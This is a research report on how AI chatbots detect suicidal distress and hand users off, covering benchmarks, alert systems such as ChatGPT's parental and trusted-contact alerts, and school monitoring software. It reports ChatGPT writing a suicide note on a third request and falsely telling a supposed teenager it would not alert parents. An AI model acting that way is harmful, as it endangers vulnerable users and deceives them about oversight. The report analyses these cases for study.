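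Three language models judge every criterion by majority vote. Rein and colleagues compared this panel with three clinicians on replies to 75 of the conversations. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The panel's kappa with the clinicians averaged 0.73, while the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.64.

On DistressBench, the best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist as they wrote. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria about not moralising and 94.5% of those about avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those about resources and 46.0% of those about calming the situation. Every imaginary user is in distress, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm with an ordinary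 user.

### Recognising a crisis without acting fully on it

Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 graded conversations. In 35.3% of these, the final reply still left out at least one resource step the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The best model left out a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%.

A missing step is often less serious than it sounds, because the model usually still offers the user some route to human help. In a random sample of 200 incomplete conversations, Rein and colleagues found that 5.5% never offered one. The final reply offered none in 18%, but most of those conversations had offered one earlier, and a real user could scroll back to it. As shares of all conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, the two figures are about 2% and 6%. Most missing steps were places where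 the model gave generic advice and the clinician wanted something specific.

A better detector would not close this gap, because the models had already recognised the crisis in all of these conversations. Across all models and runs, 713 of the conversations had criteria for both recognition and resource steps. Models fully recognised the crisis in 68% of the results, and both recognised it and completed every resource step in 44%. If they recognised every crisis but still left out steps at the same rate, the second figure would rise only to 65%. Under the cost rule, a better detector finds more dangerous cases, but an incomplete reply lowers e, the share of harm that a hand-off averts.

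Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had failed. For criteria accounting for 85% of the scoring weight lost, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion's wording, but did not consider that reply the better message without the wording. Models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations about resources. Style may explain part of this, because the models were more willing to prefer the alternative when another model had written it. The experiment cannot show whether the clinicians or the models were right about what these users needed. But it suggests that developers have to decide what a model should do after it recognises a crisis, and train or instruct it accordingly.

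A filter can also react to the wrong signal and leave a distressed user without a reply. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of an automatic filter somewhere between the model and the researchers. Replies were empty in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating pattern of distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

### What clinicians disagree about

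The clinicians who checked the DistressBench judges agreed least about identification, meaning whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. They gave the same verdict on 75.1% of these criteria, compared with 89.5% of those about resources. The evidence suggests that the lower agreement was not caused by clinicians being unable to agree on who is in danger.

Rein and colleagues attribute the clinicians' disagreement to a standard missing from the instructions. For example, if a criterion requires the reply to identify a possible suicide attempt, and the reply urges the user to call an ambulance without mentioning suicide, one clinician may pass it because it acts on the danger, while another may fail it because it doesn't name the danger. The researchers reached this explanation by ruling out two others, subtle distress and vague criteria. Clinicians agreed slightly less when the user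 stated the distress openly (74.0%) than when it was implicit (79.3%), and quoting the user's exact words in a criterion made no difference. The researchers did not test their explanation directly, but a clearer instruction would be an easy way to do so.

Clinicians also disagree about users. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and in some with no risk. Pairs of clinicians chose the same severity level for suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, but agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the model had shown sound clinical judgement. A service that reserves its stronger hand-offs for "severe" cases would therefore depend on the less reliable of these two judgements.

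Deciding when to hand off a conversation is even harder. Rein and colleagues asked their clinicians to rate individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send them. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, so Rein and colleagues withdrew their analysis of how replies change from turn to turn. DistressBench therefore provides no agreed answer about which turn should trigger a hand-off.

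Psychologists agreed more when they judged the user instead of the reply. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, five psychologists marked the turns at which a simulated user was at risk. When more than one found risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same turn in 61.3% of cases and more than one turn apart in 25.4%. A developer could use such labels to judge whether a hand-off came at about the right time, but it would be a mistake to treat a one-turn difference as an error.

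### Asking a question first

Some messages are ambiguous because the user has left something out. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes safety rules under which "I can't take it anymore" signals a crisis if it is about the user's life, but not if it is about a breakup. When the message doesn't make clear which the user means, a chatbot can ask before deciding whether to hand off the conversation.

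A question is useful only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose a worrying answer again has a likelihood ratio of 10, because 80% of users in danger would give one, along with 8% of safe users. A reassuring answer then multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.22. If the threshold for a hand-off is 5%, asking can change the decision when the probability of danger is between about 0.5% and 19%. Below that range, even a worrying answer would leave the probability under the threshold. Above it, the service should hand off even after a reassuring answer, so it need not wait for one.

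The table applies this to 1,000 conversations, 80 of them dangerous, that the hypothetical detector from earlier sections flagged. As before, H is 100c. The last two rows give the harm averted minus the cost of the hand-offs.

| | Hand off at once | Ask, and hand off after a worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases handed off | 80 | 64 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 0 | 16 |
| False alarms | 920 | 74 |
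| Net gain if e = 0.2 | 600c | 1,142c |
| Net gain if e = 1 | 7,000c | 6,262c |

Asking people removes most of the false alarms but misses 16 people who gave a reassuring answer. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the hand-off averts only a fifth of the harm, but not if it averts all of it.

False reassurance accounts for the 16 missed cases, and more would be missed if more users hid their intentions. If only half of those in danger gave a worrying answer, along with 5% of safe users, the upper limit of the useful range would fall from 19% to 9%. Asking a question also delays the hand-off by at least one turn, and the user may leave before the next. In the example with e = 0.2, asking would become the worse policy if 29 of the 64 people left before the hand-off.

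A chatbot can avoid much of this by giving a helpline number and asking its question in the same reply. Giving the number has so little downside that there is seldom a reason to wait for the answer. The chatbot then needs the answer only to decide whether to take a more intrusive step, such as sending the conversation to a human reviewer.

Many models are poor at asking about risk. Vowels and colleagues scored 125 configurations of 33 models. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The researchers warn that a conversation can become unsafe if the model never returns to an ambiguous disclosure. A model that recognises possible danger but does not explore it has no good basis for choosing between a helpline and a stronger response.

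### A system that asks and one that assumes the worst

*Risk Governance* describes a safety system from Sword Health, a digital health company that funded the study. A small classifier reads the whole conversation at each turn and flags possible danger. A larger model then checks the flag against a written policy. If it confirms the danger, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its next reply. The policy requires clarifying ambiguous statements before escalating. These include figurative language, hopelessness and passive suicidal thoughts (wishing to be dead without meaning to act). But the policy also lists passive thoughts among the triggers for the full self-harm instructions, so a developer who copied it would have to decide which rule takes priority.

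The psychologists graded the chatbot's response to danger in four categories. Proper escalation meant a clear response in proportion to the risk. Under-escalation meant the chatbot noticed the danger but did too little or returned to ordinary conversation too soon. Over-escalation meant responding with more urgency than the message justified, such as treating a weak signal as confirmed danger without asking. The fourth category was failure to respond at all. On this scale, a chatbot can be wrong to hand off immediately even if the user later turns out to be in danger.

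In the test, a language model played 200 imaginary patients, and the psychologists graded the conversations without knowing that the study compared two conditions. The table gives the estimated share of responses in each category.

| | GPT-5-chat alone | With the system | Qwen3.5-27B alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Under-escalation | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
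| Over-escalation | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No response to the danger | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

These results support the argument about detectors. Even without the system, both chatbots almost always responded to the danger in some way, and nearly all of the improvement came from more complete responses.

The study provides much less evidence about clarifying questions because it did not test them separately from the rest of the system. It also graded escalation only in conversations that contained danger. Clarifying questions would have been most useful in the roughly 15% of safe conversations that the system wrongly flagged, but nobody assessed how the chatbot treated those users.

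In 35% of the dangerous conversations, the system first flagged danger at least one turn after a psychologist had, and in another 8% it never did. The comparison is harsh because it uses the first turn that any of the psychologists marked. The published figures don't show whether clarifying questions added to the delay.

Lyu and colleagues took the opposite approach to ambiguity. Their system for checking a chatbot's replies never asks the user anything. If it cannot establish a fact, it assumes the more cautious answer, so a possible sign of crisis counts as a crisis. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled on the system's four rules. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must contain 988 or 911, and a reply to someone in moderate distress must suggest a licensed professional. A language model answers 15 factual questions about the exchange, a text search answers a sixteenth, and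 a program applies the rules to the answers.

Lyu and colleagues tested the rules on 500 health-related prompts that look risky but that most safety models in a group had judged harmless. Only 56 replies passed unchanged. The system added a referral to 364 and replaced 80 with a fallback message. When they recalculated the results with unknown facts counted as harmless, 471 replies passed, so the treatment of missing information mattered far more than the rules. Sending every case with an unknown fact to a human would have diverted 431 of the 500, which would take about 72 hours to review at ten minutes each.

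The two psychologists saw these drawbacks but kept the cautious assumption. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that this assumption catches any crisis the alternatives would miss, and they consider the system unready for users. They tested only single messages, so the system could not ask a question. Asking would help if the prompts lacked the necessary facts, but not if the language model's instructions were unclear. Lyu and colleagues did not test which was the case.

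### When the user declines help

A hand-off to a helpline works only if the user accepts it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each referral up to ten times, and then began to talk about medieval history.

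Every chatbot referred the user to outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in the first reply. After that, the chatbots differed greatly in persistence, which Nepal and colleagues measured as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. The table includes the most and least persistent chatbots and one that combined referrals with questions. Its last two columns cover replies after a refusal and before the change of subject.

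| | Average persistence | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 kept asking whether the user was safe, but after the first refusal it almost always stopped recommending that the user contact someone else. This is a risk of using questions as a third option, because they can replace a hand-off indefinitely. The scripted user almost never answered the safety questions, so the study cannot show how the chatbot would have responded to a worrying answer. After the user changed the subject, Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral at least once in 76% of conversations.

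Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five product lines, and the newer version stopped referring sooner in all five, though some differences were tiny. The severity of the disclosure made a modest difference. On average, chatbots kept referring through 1.26 more refusals when users said they intended to act than when they disclosed passive thoughts.

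Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The study used no real users and tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety features of consumer apps. Repeating a phone number that someone has just refused probably averts less harm each time and may drive the person away. But a refusal doesn't reduce the danger, so it is a reason to try a different hand-off. The chatbot could ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, as only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal did. It could also suggest a friend, which was associated with more contact than suggesting a professional in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues.

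## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She had left a job in public health policy, become anxious and depressed, and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression, and her parents had helped her find a therapist. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations on her laptop.

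ChatGPT did make the weakest kind of hand-off. It urged her to see a professional and told her about the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she called. It also refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Asking for a suicide note is about as clear a sign of danger as a user can give a chatbot, but ChatGPT did not yet have a feature for alerting a relative or friend.

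Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reports that Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but thinks it took the place of people. Without it, Reiley says, more of Sophie's distress would have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents, and "she might be alive today". Reiley says any competent therapist would have assessed Sophie's suicide risk. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie did not want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do so. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would like a trained 988 counsellor to be able to join such a conversation.

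These judgements are made in hindsight, and nobody can know what a stronger hand-off would have achieved. It had a better chance here than in most cases because Sophie's parents lived with her, were already trying to help, and mainly lacked the information. But she might well have declined to nominate a trusted contact. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final* reports that she told "Harry" to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

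### What OpenAI's estimates count

OpenAI published its estimates, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, in October 2025. NPR applied the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people a week. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. At the same rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week. NPR was still using the 2025 estimates that month.

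The figure for messages covers more than the figure for users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Neither figure measures how many people are in danger, since both omit anyone who hides their intentions and may include some people who were never at risk. The weekly figures also cannot be added up over a year, because someone who returns to the subject every week is counted every week.

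OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and false alarms can inflate the estimates. Wrongly flagging one safe user in 1,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure.

The signs can also be spread across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until they are read alongside an earlier chat. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the system that triggers alerts has improved.

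### How an alert reaches a parent or friend

OpenAI introduced parental alerts first, in September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager can send the invitation to link their accounts, and safety alerts are then on by default. If automated systems detect possible signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company contacts the parent by email, text and push notification if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI has since added alerts for signs of disordered eating and for accounts it deactivates over conversations about violence.

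Trusted Contact followed in May 2026 and extends the same automated detection, followed by human review, to adults. The user nominates a contact, who has a week to accept. When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. If the reviewers confirm the concern, the contact receives a message with the general reason and advice on checking in, but no transcript.

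The warning may do some good on its own, since the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues linked such suggestions with more contact. OpenAI also tells users that if they have not seen the warning, nobody will review the conversation and the contact will not be alerted.

OpenAI's help page for parents, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, mentions no such warning for teenagers. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager who believed that would have good reason to feel deceived if a parent then got an alert and came to check on them.

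Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the recipient then has to find out how serious the danger is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking directly about suicide, and says research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. Most friends and parents have no training in how to respond to the answer. Leaving out the transcript therefore lowers c, the cost of an alert, and probably also e, the share of harm that an alert averts.

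### What human review does to the numbers

OpenAI does not publish how accurate its detector or its reviewers are, but the example from the start of this report shows how human review can filter a detector's flags. In that example, the detector flagged 10,890 of 1,000,000 conversations, and 900 of the flagged conversations were dangerous. Suppose a human reviewer reads every flagged conversation with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The reviewer would escalate 765 of the 900 dangerous conversations and about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones.

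The PPV rises from 8% to about 60%. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 76.5%, because the detector must now flag a case and the reviewer must confirm it. The detector misses 100 dangerous conversations, and the reviewer dismisses another 135.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on the probability of danger needed to justify an alert. Of the 9,625 conversations the reviewer dismisses, 1.4% are dangerous. If the threshold for an alert is lower than that, the service should skip the review and alert on every flag. With H at 100c and e = 0.2, the threshold is 5%, and review raises the net gain from 7,110c to 14,035c before the cost of the reviewers. It is therefore worthwhile if reading a conversation costs less than about 0.64c. With e = 1, the threshold is 1%, and review lowers the net gain from 79,110c to 75,235c.

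These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic because both judge the same text. A short story narrated by a suicidal character might mislead both, and a reviewer who knows that the detector flagged the text may be inclined to agree. The table shows what happens as their mistakes coincide.

| | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Overall sensitivity |
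|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 90% |
| Reviewer with unrelated errors | 765 | 500 | 60% | 76.5% |
| Reviewer clears only 70% of the safe conversations flagged | 765 | 2,997 | 20% | 76.5% |
| Errors overlap completely | 850 | 9,990 | 8% | 85% |

In the last row, the reviewer wrongly flags every safe conversation that the detector wrongly flagged, so review removes no false alarms. Sensitivity is higher than with unrelated errors because 100 of the 150 dangerous conversations (out of 1,000) that the reviewer would miss never reach the reviewer. A company that measured its reviewers on ordinary conversations could therefore badly overestimate the PPV of its alerts. It would need to measure them on safe conversations that its own detector had flagged.

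Review would be more reliable if reviewers had information the detector lacked. The chatbot could get such information by asking the user questions, but ChatGPT now seems to ask teenagers fewer. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent it prompts that called for crisis resources. Nearly all its replies contained a question before August 2026, compared with 13% after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that month.

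### An outside test of the parental alerts

The institute, which is part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, also tried to find out what triggers an alert to a parent. Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

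In separate tests lasting weeks, two linked accounts each produced two alerts. Before the August launch, the alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, both arrived within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says.

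OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute then checked and found that some of its new accounts had been linked long enough to be eligible and others had not, but it did not publish how many. If the system caught 76.5% of such cases, as in the example above, the chance of getting no alert from any of three eligible accounts would be about 1%. So unless almost none of the accounts were eligible, the test is decent evidence that alerts often fail to arrive in a new user's first crisis.

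The explanation about history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, but they had presumably been linked for longer too. An alert three hours after the first serious disclosure also doesn't fit well with a system that requires weeks of evidence. Another possibility is that human reviewers dismissed some of the scripted conversations as tests.

The number of alerts per prompt is not a useful measure, although Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts it in the headline. A parent needs one timely alert about a crisis, and a separate message for each of the 251 prompts that warranted crisis resources would be intolerable. The delays are a more serious problem. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported in 2025 that alerts were expected to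 arrive hours after a flag. By contrast, some of the teen mental health apps the institute tested led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

### Most people in danger may never enrol

An alert can reach only someone who has agreed to receive it. If one in ten users in danger has a trusted contact, the two-stage system in the example would send alerts in fewer than 8% of dangerous cases. A perfect detector with perfect reviewers would raise that only to 10%, while doubling enrolment alone would raise it to about 15%.

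OpenAI has done little to make Trusted Contact easy to find. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) signed up for ChatGPT for the first time and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Wilcox thinks OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

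That would help, but people at high risk have their own reasons to refuse. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and she doubts that a chatbot can overcome that belief. Members of Whiteside's focus groups, however, wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they came from peer support groups, so they had already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. If it is mainly people like them who enrol, the feature will have the same weakness as REACH VET, which mostly flagged veterans whom staff already knew.

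Wilcox points out that a user who has enrolled can still switch to an account with no trusted contact, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress.

### What an alert can cost at home

OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it would rather alert a parent who can help than say nothing. For most families this seems right. After a false alarm, the parent has had a frightening evening and the teenager is embarrassed, but they talk. People still lose privacy even when the alert includes no transcript, because an adult who was never in danger can't make a friend forget a message that links their name with suicide.

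In some homes an alert could do much more damage. One of the institute's fictional teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her life in danger. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure in her case, as it did in the others, although the alert would have gone to her father and she urgently needed help from someone else. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and OpenAI's help page for parents describes no other recipient. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

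If just 5% of alerts went to such homes and did 20 times the usual harm there, the average harm from an alert would nearly double, and so would the threshold. Reviewers could look for signs of abuse in the conversation and send those cases to a crisis service. This would be better than raising the threshold for every family, which would leave more teenagers in safe homes without help. Harmful alerts are less of a problem with Trusted Contact because users choose the recipient themselves.

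### Whether alerts stop people confiding

The most important drawback may be that people in danger say less, though there is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Sophie Rottenberg asked for privacy before she disclosed anything, and about a fifth of the people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had turned to AI because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. These people wanted confidentiality, but we don't know how many would have stayed silent without it. In Whiteside's focus groups, some people at risk wanted a monitored service, at least when they could choose who would be told.

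Alerts could do more harm than good if they made enough users stop confiding in ChatGPT. Suppose that, for users in danger who would confide in ChatGPT if it had no alerts, its replies alone avert 5% of the harm, an alert averts a further 20%, and the two-stage system alerts someone in 76.5% of cases. If all of these users had a trusted contact, about 75% of them would have to stop confiding before the alerts did more harm than good. If only one in ten had a contact but the fear of being reported spread to everyone, the figure would be about 23%. These estimates leave out any downsides of the alerts themselves. Low enrolment therefore limits the benefit of alerts without necessarily limiting the fear of them.

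Reiley's account of her daughter's death raises the possibility that confiding in a chatbot keeps people from confiding in friends and therapists. If it does, ChatGPT's replies could be doing net harm, and someone who stopped using it because of the alerts might be better off. A person with nobody else to talk to would more likely be worse off.

OpenAI's design makes its false alarms unusually visible. If everyone in the example had a trusted contact, 10,890 users would see the warning that ChatGPT might notify that person, and 9,990 of them would not be in danger. After human review, only about 1,265 contacts would receive a message, which spares most families a false alarm, but the users would already have seen the warning. Warning people is more honest than reporting them in secret, and it gives them a chance to reach out first. OpenAI could learn a lot by checking whether people who see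 the warning become less willing to discuss suicide in later conversations, or remove their contact.

### The figures OpenAI has not published

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls, and a company spokesperson told NPR of "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, but OpenAI has given no numbers for either. It also has not published how many conversations its systems flag for these alerts, what share of them reviewers pass on, how often reviewers meet the one-hour target, or what happens after a parent or friend receives a message. Most of these would be simple counts from its own records. The sensitivity of the whole system would be harder to estimate, because someone would have to look for dangerous conversations among those the detector did not flag.

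Without these figures, it is hard to judge Wilcox's verdict that Trusted Contact is "kind of a small step in the right direction". She objects that it puts the responsibility back on the user. This is a strong objection because the people least able to ask for help are the least likely to set the feature up. A counsellor who joined the conversation would know how to assess the risk, and the user would not need to have enrolled beforehand. The obstacle is staffing, since speaking with 1.5 million users a week for 20 minutes each would take about 12,500 full-time counsellors, before counting false alarms. Many users would decline, and a higher threshold for involving a counsellor would reduce the number further, so a company could start with the small group in the most immediate danger.

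## School software that flags students' messages

ChatGPT can alert a parent or friend only if someone has enrolled. School monitoring software mostly doesn't have this problem, because schools turn it on for every student who uses their laptops or accounts. Journalists have also obtained some records of what schools did with the alerts.

### From a student's typing to an alert

About 1,500 US school districts use software called Gaggle to monitor roughly 6 million students, according to Bryan and Lurye's *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. An algorithm scans what students write or search for, at any hour, on a school device or while logged in to a school account. When it detects possible signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the problem may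 be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and phones school officials if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

Gaggle uses three levels of concern in Lawrence, Kansas, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. It records swearing and other minor violations without alerting anyone. "Questionable content" leads to a non-urgent alert to administrators, and a "potential student situation" leads to an immediate phone call, text and email. In its reply to a records request by Budington (*Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*), the district said a mention of suicide with no sign of an imminent threat belongs in the middle level.

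Two rival products, GoGuardian's Beacon and Lightspeed Alert, work in much the same way. Beacon sorts signs of suicide risk into stages such as research, ideation and active planning, and GoGuardian (2021) offered schools an optional team to review active-planning alerts around the clock. At a Florida school that was testing Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), a student journalist said "they were taken away like five minutes later".

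*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve monitor students around the clock wherever they are, six mention human reviewers, and two may contact the police after hours. Six is probably an undercount, because the paper lists Gaggle, which uses human reviewers, among the companies without them.

The school usually decides what to do with an alert. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. RAND researchers who interviewed school staff write in Time that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to read them.

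### What four districts know about their alerts

Journalists have found partial figures for four districts, all of them Gaggle customers at the time.

| District and period | Alerts | Judged non-issues | Police contact or involuntary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas (10 months) | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds | No figure |
| Polk County, Florida (4 years) | Nearly 500 | No figure | 72 involuntary examinations |
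| Vancouver, Washington (1 year) | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | No figure | No figure |
| Owasso, Oklahoma (2023–24) | Close to 1,000 | No figure | No figure |

The only figure for false alarms comes from Lawrence. School officials judged the alerts, and the AP counted their verdicts using data from a records request. Lurye gives no criteria for a "non-issue", and the district told Budington that it had no audits of Gaggle's accuracy. The officials may have dismissed alerts about students who were in danger. They may also have counted an alert about drugs or nudity as a real issue when nobody's life was at risk, so the third of alerts they didn't dismiss is not a positive predictive value for suicide or violence. In the first few weeks, only nine of 188 alerts were in the most urgent category.

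These false alarms had already passed Gaggle's reviewers. More than 200 of them, about a quarter, came from homework. Elsewhere, software has flagged students for visiting pages with the text of *Romeo and Juliet*, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, and for messages about hunting trips, according to Reason (2024). A reviewer who sees only a screenshot may be unable to tell whether a student is writing an essay about despair or confessing to feeling it.

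Gaggle was still far more selective than the keyword filter that Lawrence ran alongside it. Over the same few weeks, the filter produced 546,572 detections and Gaggle produced 408. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, the free version of Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 in New Franklin, Missouri. The district has about 400 students, so that is at least 500 alerts per student.

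In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to an involuntary examination under the Baker Act, according to figures that police officers working in the schools reported at school board meetings. The Florida law lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others. An examination means somebody thought the student might be at risk, not that the alert was correct.

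The districts also seem to count different things. Vancouver's alerts involved about 10% of its students in a year. Polk has more than 100,000 students and counted about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 800 students. Differences between the students are unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap. Polk's safety programme may have counted only the alerts that reached it. If so, the share of all Gaggle alerts that ended in an examination would be much lower than one in seven.

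Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment*. The one published false-alarm figure therefore no longer describes the system in use. O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of human reviewers on ManagedMethods' website.

### The harms of a false alarm

A flagged message can lead to a student's arrest. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to Lurye, her parents' lawsuit alleges that she was strip-searched and could not speak to them until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the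 school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school, which leaves them little room for a gentler response.

Coercive care can do harm even when the people ordering it mean well. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Nobody has published how the 72 students in Polk County fared. Emanuel and colleagues found evidence that involuntary hospitalisation can raise the risk of death in borderline cases, which is a reason to find out, though some of these students may have been evaluated without being hospitalised.

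Other students lose control of private information. Bryan and Lurye found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students in Vancouver to school officials as gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. An alert can out a student even when it is right that the student is at risk.

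The records can also leak. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents because Gaggle's links to its screenshots needed no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their phones, which means the most recent and sensitive documents have the weakest protection.

Alerts also take up staff time, which is easier to overlook. Lawrence's superintendent apologised to administrators and mental health staff for alerts sent outside working hours, many of which could have waited. Some staff had not been trained and did not know what the notifications were. If each of Lawrence's roughly 800 non-issues took half an hour to resolve, they would have used 400 hours in ten months, not counting any effect of alert fatigue. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 over three years, about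 as much as employing one more counsellor.

Students who know about the monitoring may hide more. One girl in Owasso told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". A false alarm can therefore lead to missed cases later, and the same might happen with chatbot users who fear being reported. But a former superintendent near Seattle described a middle-school pupil, possibly a trafficking victim, who deliberately used the monitoring by writing messages that they knew a staff member would read.

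### Which students bear the most risk

Students without a computer at home have to do their private writing on a school device, so they are monitored more than classmates who have one. The software may also make more mistakes about some groups. The Pitch cites an ACLU report that algorithms are worse at interpreting Black dialects and that hate speech detection tools disproportionately flag posts by Black students. Gaggle announced in 2023 that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

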